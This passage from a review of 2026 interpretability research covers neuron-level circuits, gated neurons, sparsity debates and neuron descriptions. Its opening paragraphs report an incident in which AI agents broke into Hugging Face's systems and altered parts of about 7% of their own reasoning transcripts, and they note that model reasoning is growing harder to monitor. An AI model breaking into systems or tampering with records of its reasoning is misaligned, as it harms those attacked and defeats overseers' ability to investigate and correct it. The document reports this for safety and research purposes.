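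A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind changed direction partly because of how it judged the methods, while Lindsey puts more weight on what safety work now needs. One concern is that a model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

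Lindsey's other main reason is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens. The case Henry discusses shows why text alone may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not query the main model involved.

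## 2026: the case for studying neurons directly

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more features than they have neurons. In 2026, several groups studied the neurons of current models again and found them much easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested.

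### What a gated neuron does

In GPT-2, a neuron's activation depends on one dot product with the stream. Most newer models have gated MLPs, in which every neuron has two input vectors and one output vector. In the notation of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a neuron that reads the vector x adds

σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the residual stream. The first factor is the gate. In Llama and Qwen models σ is the SiLU function, which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The product of the first two factors is the neuron's activation. Here are four invented cases:

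| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Strong push along w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Strong push against w_out |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost none |

When the gate is open, the neuron can push in two opposite directions, and the model may use them for different purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w_out, which promotes the word "John". Looking up the words that w_out promotes would therefore give the opposite of the neuron's actual effect. For this reason, researchers now often treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, sometimes called poles.

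### Circuits without a dictionary

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned the belief that circuits of neurons must be far larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They think this belief came partly from an unfair comparison. Earlier work had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Each coordinate sums contributions from all the neurons, and nothing ties a concept to a single coordinate. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

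The rest of the gap closed when they changed the way they scored neurons. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and can be imprecise in deep models. Relevance patching (RelP) takes one. For a neuron with activation v, its score is

(v on the base − v on the source) × ∂m/∂v

where m is the logit difference. The derivative comes from a linearised copy of the model, much like the one behind attribution graphs, which also freezes the sigmoid inside each SiLU. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as in a gated neuron, RelP also halves the gradient. If the factors are 3 and 2, each factor times its gradient gives 6, so the two shares would add up to 12. Halving them gives 3 and 3, which add up to the true product.

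The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues found a circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others, setting everything outside the circuit to its average. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the logit difference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. (The circuit count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.) SAE circuits of the same quality were about as large, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit.

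The connections, however, are far too numerous for anyone to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated the Dallas example from the work on attribution graphs, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Because they knew which groups to look for, this match is weaker evidence than their interventions. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" neurons produced capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could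 switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

Studying neurons directly can therefore give the same kind of result without training a transcoder. Because neurons are the model's own parts, it also avoids one of the worst problems with transcoders, that the replacement may compute the right output by a different mechanism. The linearised copy is used only to choose which neurons to examine, and the ablations are then run in the original model.

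### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can make up small circuits, but a neuron can be part of a circuit without having a clear meaning. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the stronger claim that most neurons do have a clear meaning. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, so the essay is partly a retraction.

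That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

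InceptionV1 had also seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. With later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. The small versions were not the worst at mixing unrelated concepts, as they should have been if a lack of space caused the mixing. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), which summarizes the essay, adds that layers Cammarata restricted to very few neurons also stayed readable, and that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

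Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look mixed are explained by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and picks up related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

This seems right about that neuron, but it makes the general claim hard to refute. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a researcher who looks hard enough will usually find a link. Watching the neuron grow is much better evidence than finding a plausible link afterwards.

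The same difficulty affects the essay's best-known numbers. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on which activations the researcher ignores as too weak. For example, a "Titanic" neuron activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The results can also depend on the tool. Some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata advises against treating the estimate as a precise score.

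In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

Avrahamy and colleagues, writing six months before Cammarata, held the older view that most neurons mix several concepts. They multiply a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding matrix and look for nearby directions that strongly affect a few words and barely affect the rest. After finding one, they mask its words and search again, 50 times per vector. Removing one of these "vocabulary channels" from the weights could switch off some of a neuron's activations while leaving others intact. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions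 that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based mainly on the texts that activate it.

The ablations are evidence that neurons have many functions, but the number of channels is not, since the search returns up to 50 for any neuron. The ablation results are compatible with Cammarata's estimate if the channels are closely related or if most of them matter only at weak activations.

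### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons are sparse, whether each has only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict what it does.

The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token. To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by 2.9%. This small rise is an average, so a few kinds of text could account for most of it.

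To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is better than checking whether the activating texts look alike, because it is based on what the model does with the neuron. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

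AI agents then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado. A description could pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather.
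- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the guesses replaced the real values. They undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored at all. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that can be restored, the guesses restore about 0.058. This test is harder because the guesses need to have the right size and position.
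- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The descriptions work best for extreme activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues also found that these activations account for most of the neuron's influence on later components. The results therefore provide little evidence about weak activations.

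They may also be uninformative about unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict behaviour in new situations and tell us more than we would learn from reading the prompt. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. This objection seems important for safety work, because the behaviour people most want to anticipate is often behaviour that ordinary text doesn't elicit.

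### How many neurons a prediction needs

In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group of sceptics repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

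| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% in Goodfire's study also leaves out the shared expert, which the researchers never ablated. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss limit.

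Expert neurons may look clean partly because the router has already sorted the tokens each expert receives. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. The sceptics haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

Individual neurons may still be easy to read, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have one clear job. But understanding single neurons is far from understanding a prediction. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit explain a preference between two forms of one verb, with the other neurons held at their averages, whereas the larger counts are for predicting any next word. Arora and colleagues say that even their circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers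 need principled ways to group them. At Anthropic, Lindsey lists descriptions of model cognition "at different levels of abstraction" among the team's new directions.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, asked what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. The "John" neuron fires in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the word "John" both times. An automated description based on its inputs didn't mention John.

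Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to turn output vectors into words, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts only in different texts, so a neuron could still contribute to more than one concept overall.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters for circuits because a neuron's output stays in the stream for all later layers to read. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so, unlike the early work on knowledge neurons, they found no single place where a fact is stored. The neurons involved did generally represent concepts related to the fact.

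*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether this is of practical use. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected if neurons have clear outputs but mixed inputs, since the "John" neuron would be a poor detector of either passwords or Gospels. For steering, where only the output matters, the neurons' output vectors did about as well as trained methods.

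Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base version neuron by neuron, without training a new dictionary, because both models have the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also applied it to models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the training methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

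### The residual stream and attention

Even if every neuron had one clear job, that would not refute superposition, because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, superposition and polysemanticity are different things. Three such neurons could write the three overlapping directions of the earlier two-dimensional example, and a later component that reads one concept would still get interference from the others.

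Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects real models to look like this, with compression in the stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression more, since 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, researchers can read the MLPs neuron by neuron but still need another method, such as a learned dictionary or a lens, for the stream that connects them.

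Directions in the residual stream may not have fixed meanings either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised the vectors to do this, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is. Still, a gated neuron adds the same vector at many strengths, and reading that vector as a list of words assumes that it represents the same concept at every strength.

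Attention is a larger gap. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, as attribution graphs do, so a circuit of neurons can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. Some tasks may depend mostly on where heads attend, which might explain why deleting neurons had no effect on the Mary and John task in Li and Subramani's experiments.
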